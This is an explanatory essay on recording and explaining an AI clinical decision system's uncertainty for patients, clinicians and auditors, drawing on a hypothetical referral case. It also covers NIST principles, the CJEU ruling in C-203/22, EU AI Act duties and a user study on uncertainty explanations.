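Two mistakes can be equally likely but differ in how easily they can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, but it cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person. The agent should therefore pause before sending the email, even if it is just as sure of the address as it was of the file.

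### What an agent should log at each step

A record of a single decision holds the probabilities, the costs and the rejected actions. An agent working through a sequence should also save the following at every step, before it learns the result:

- what it could observe, with the source and date of each item, and what it knew to be missing
- which earlier steps the action relies on
- the later effects it expected from the chosen action and the main alternative, split by type of cost
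- its confidence in this step and, separately, its forecast for the whole task
- the step number and how many steps remain
- whether it can undo the action, and at what cost

Afterwards, it should add what the step returned, any retries, and the task's final outcome. The clinic can then check forecasts from early and late steps separately and compare them with a baseline that uses only the step number.

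For B's referral, part of the log might look like this:

| Step | Action | Relies on | Chance of a correct final action | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select B's latest scan | The clinic's files | 0.78 | Yes |
| 2 | Send the scan to the specialist | Step 1 | 0.78 | No |
| 3 | Read the reply, which favours the models that gave 0.10 | Step 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | Send B home | Step 3 | 0.90 | Only by calling B back |

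If the agent had picked last year's scan, nothing in steps 2 to 4 would look wrong, and the forecast would still have risen to 0.90. An investigator who followed the third column back to step 1 would find the scan's date, provided the agent had saved that date.

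## Writing the explanation for the people who need it

An auditor could reconstruct patient B's referral from a full log, but B would probably find the log unreadable, and a busy clinician would not have time to read it. Readers also want explanations for different purposes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a developer who wants to debug a system and a regulator who wants to know whether it meets the rules. The report adds that a detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to some readers, and that a short, clear one can be incomplete. The clinic therefore needs several explanations of the same decision.

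| Reader | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ask questions, correct the records, contest the decision | What happens next and why, which data the system used, what the clinic still doesn't know |
| Clinician | Order another scan, overrule the system, act on the specialist's reply | The models' estimates, the costs, and what would change the choice |
| Auditor | Repeat the calculation, vary the inputs, compare probabilities with outcomes | The full record, the assumptions and the results of earlier checks |
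| Developer | Collect data, retrain or replace the models | The kinds of patients and features that the models often disagree about |

A developer can learn little from B's case alone, because one disagreement over a rare lesion could have many causes. The other three readers need an account of this referral, and each version should use the figures the system saved when it acted. If a language model writes the versions, the clinic should check every number and reason in them against the record.

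### What standards and laws require

The NIST report proposes that a system should give reasons for its outputs that its users can understand and that correctly reflect how the system works. It also proposes a principle called knowledge limits, under which a system operates only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough in its output. The principle doesn't specify how confident the system must be. Phillips and colleagues describe a program that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that it found a bird but can't identify the species.

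European law is binding but focuses less on uncertainty. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

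The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data concisely and understandably. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand the decision and challenge it.

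The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The ruling doesn't require anyone to state how uncertain a system was. But the system referred B because the models disagreed, so an explanation that omitted the disagreement would arguably not describe the procedure the system applied. The court did not consider such a case.

The ruling also suggests that it may be enough to tell people how different their data would have had to be to change the result. For patient A, the clinic could look for changes to the scan that would bring all five estimates below 0.20. This works less well for B, because the clinic doesn't know whether a sharper scan would have ended the disagreement.

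The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 applies when that organisation bases a decision on the output. Anyone the decision significantly affects in a way they consider harmful has a right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

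*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed some of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. The Act now distinguishes systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, from systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

| Source of the duty | Does it mention uncertainty? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's knowledge limits | Yes, it requires sufficient confidence | Voluntary |
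| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | No | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Its general transparency duty does not | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 applies from the general start date in the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* because it isn't among the listed exceptions. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also notes that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

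These duties may not help patient B much, and a clinic that explains its uncertainty will often be doing more than the law requires. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products, so if the clinic's system counts as one, Article 13 would apply from August 2028. The European Commission may also limit that duty where product law already gives equal protection. Article 86 covers only Annex III uses, so it would not apply to a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The GDPR right would apply only if the system made the decision without a doctor.

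### How people use explanations of uncertainty

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. This is much like the clinic's choice between treating B and asking a specialist.

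One group also read reasons for the system's uncertainty, which the researchers produced with Sun and colleagues' fact-checking method and lightly edited. Another group read reasons for the verdict. The rest saw only the verdict and the percentage, restated in a sentence.

| Result | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | Verdict and number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
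| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found explanations of the system's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number, but no more helpful than reasons for the verdict. Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on how often people relied on the system, how much they trusted it or how confident they were in their decisions. The explanations didn't noticeably improve those decisions either. The three groups made good choices 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time, where a good choice means using a right verdict or doing more research on a wrong one.

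The experiment may not have shown the full benefit of explaining uncertainty, because Warren and colleagues made wrong verdicts as likely as right ones to come with high certainty. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Favoring high-certainty verdicts could not improve their choices here, but it could have if the system had been calibrated. The participants were also crowdworkers, and doctors reading about their own patients might behave differently.

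People who trusted the system more tended to follow its verdicts more and use the evidence less. Half the verdicts were wrong, so more trust would not have been a sign of success either. This result needs caution, however, because the study also reports that trust and following the system were negatively correlated within each group, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation overall.

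Participants said they used the evidence itself in 68% of their decisions, more than the explanation (52%) or the certainty figure (31%). Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The clinic should therefore show B's scan next to the explanation, not in another program. But people who read reasons were less likely to open all the evidence, and a doctor might also read about the lesion instead of looking at it.

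**Numbers and words.** All three groups saw a percentage, so the experiment did not compare numbers with words or with showing no uncertainty. Sun and colleagues cite research in which people found numbers hard to put in context. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" may be easier to understand, but they often don't match the model's uncertainty and can make it seem more confident than it is. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite, such phrases reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. A clinic can use both by putting a number in plain words, such as "about 1 in 10".

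**Contrastive explanations.** Phillips and colleagues cite research suggesting that people understand why a system did something more easily than why it did not do something else. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which contrasting information that exposed inconsistencies helped people think more critically about an AI system's predictions. For B, this favours giving the reason for the review first, then comparing it with immediate treatment.

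The experiments by Watson, Bley, Mikriukov and their colleagues measured the quality of feature attributions, not how readers used them, so they can't show whether a doctor would make better decisions if each feature's share came with a range. A clinic that wants to add ranges should compare doctors' decisions with and without them.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to faithfulness. In the ranking study by Sun and colleagues, participants slightly preferred the simpler version of the method for overall quality, although the version with attention steering was more faithful in automatic tests. Agreement among participants was moderate to low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities, and the clinic has to test each one separately.

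### Three explanations of B's referral

The patient's version could read:

> We would like a specialist to look at your scan before we decide whether to treat you. Our computer system compared your scan and records with those of past patients, but its five models gave different estimates of how likely you are to have the disease. Three estimated the chance at about 1 in 10, and two at about 6 in 10. We have seen few patients like you, and your scan is blurred. The specialist can tell us which estimate to use. If it is 1 in 10, we will suggest that you go home, although you could still have the disease. If it is 6 in 10, we will suggest treatment, although you may turn out not to need it. You can ask to see or correct the records we used, and you can ask a doctor to reconsider this decision.

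This version leaves out the average of 0.30, which would only confuse B because no model gave that figure. More seriously, it doesn't mention that the clinic treats a missed disease as four times as bad as needless treatment. B might disagree with that weighting but can't object without knowing about it, so the doctor should discuss it with B before any treatment.

The clinician's version is shorter on background and gives the figures she needs to check the choice:

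> We recommend that a specialist review B's scan before treatment is decided. Three models put the probability of disease at 0.10, and two put it at 0.60. Treatment is the better choice above 0.20, so the models disagree about what to do. Counting a missed disease as a loss of 100 and needless treatment as 25, the expected loss is 13 with a review (including its fee of 3), 17.5 with immediate treatment and 30 if B goes home now. The models disagree because two of them give the rare lesion much more weight than the other three do, and the blurred scan adds to the disagreement. The records include few similar patients, and we do not know whether a sharper scan would help. The review will show which estimate to use, but not whether B has the disease. Sending B home is the better choice if the review supports 0.10, and treatment is better if it supports 0.60. If the fee and any harm from waiting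 total more than 7.5, immediate treatment is better than a review.

The clinician doesn't learn from this who set the costs, or that the calculation assumes the specialist is always right. She also doesn't learn that disease rates among past patients with a score of 0.30 differed greatly between the two hospitals. She could use that information if she knew where B came from, but the clinic should correct the models instead of relying on each doctor to adjust for the difference.

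The auditor needs those missing facts:

> The system chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, counting 100 for a missed disease, 25 for needless treatment and 3 for a specialist's review. Its five models, weighted equally, estimate the probability of disease at 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, which averages 0.30. The expected cost is 13 for a review first, 17.5 for treating at once and 30 for sending the patient home, so the system recommends the review. It would recommend treating at once if the review cost more than 7.5. These figures assume that one of the five models is right, that the specialist can always identify which estimate is right, and that waiting does no harm. If the specialist is right less than about 84% of the time, the review is not worth its cost. Of 200 past patients with a score of 0.30, 60 were sick, but the rate was 15% among the 120 from one hospital and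 52.5% among the 80 from the other, and the score does not take the hospital into account. The variance between the models is 0.06, and it falls to 0.01 when the system hides the lesion and the blur. The lesion accounts for 0.035 of the difference and the blur for 0.015, though a different choice of comparison patients could change these shares. The scan and records, the software version, the time of the decision and the names of the people who set the costs are attached.

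Even this version doesn't explain how each network got from the scan to its estimate. It also can't show that the clinic's costs are reasonable or that its referrals generally help patients. An auditor would have to judge those from many cases.

If B asked for the auditor's version, the clinic or its supplier might object that it contained trade secrets or other patients' data. When an organisation objects on these grounds to disclosing information that the GDPR entitles someone to, the ruling in C-203/22 requires it to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

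The clinic can test each version by giving it to someone who has not seen the case and asking questions that its intended reader should be able to answer. A patient should be able to say what will happen if the specialist supports the lower estimate. A clinician should be able to say what the system would have done if all five models had given 0.30, and an auditor should be able to calculate the 13.

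### Common failures

**False precision.** An explanation that gives B's risk as "30.0%" suggests a careful measurement, although the models' estimates range from 10% to 60%. Two signs of false precision are that the last digits change whenever the clinic retrains the models and that nobody can say how many similar patients the figure comes from. Numbers can also make weak evidence look strong. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' study took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed the sources' names.

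Readers may also misunderstand a precise figure. In that experiment, the system judged one claim false with 31% certainty. This can't have been the probability that the verdict was right, because the more likely of two possible verdicts must have a probability of at least 50%. The researchers had calculated the certainty from entropy, but a reader could easily take it for a probability. Every percentage in an explanation should come with the event it refers to, as in "a 10% chance that you have the disease".

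**Hedging everything** hides how uncertainty differs between patients. If the explanations for A and B both use theword "may possibly" about the disease, the doctor can't tell that the models' estimates agree for A and differ for B. To detect this, the clinic can remove the patients' names and ask a colleague to match each explanation to its patient. It can also check many cases to see whether the wording becomes firmer as the models' estimates move closer together. The fix is to tie each doubt to something specific, such as the rare lesion, and leave out hedges that apply to every patient.

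A fluent reason can hide a weak estimate. "The system asked for a review because the scan shows a rare lesion that can be a sign of disease" sounds reasonable, but it could also describe a patient for whom all five models gave 0.60, whom the system would have treated at once. An audit that changes the estimates would expose the problem, because the stated reason would stay the same even when the models agreed.

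**Readers can't interpret some reasons.** In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had invested in building it. The system correctly judged this false, but with only 31% certainty. One reason it gave for its low certainty was that the evidence contained the words "never generate", which matched the claim. But those words came from a headline disputing the quotation behind the claim. Either the model had misread the headline or the explanation was wrong about what the model had done, and a reader could not tell which. One participant called some of the explanations of uncertainty "very contradictory and confused". Showing the whole headline would at least let the reader see that it counts against the claim. For B, the equivalent is to mark the lesion on the scan, so that the doctor can judge whether it deserves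 the weight that two of the models gave it.
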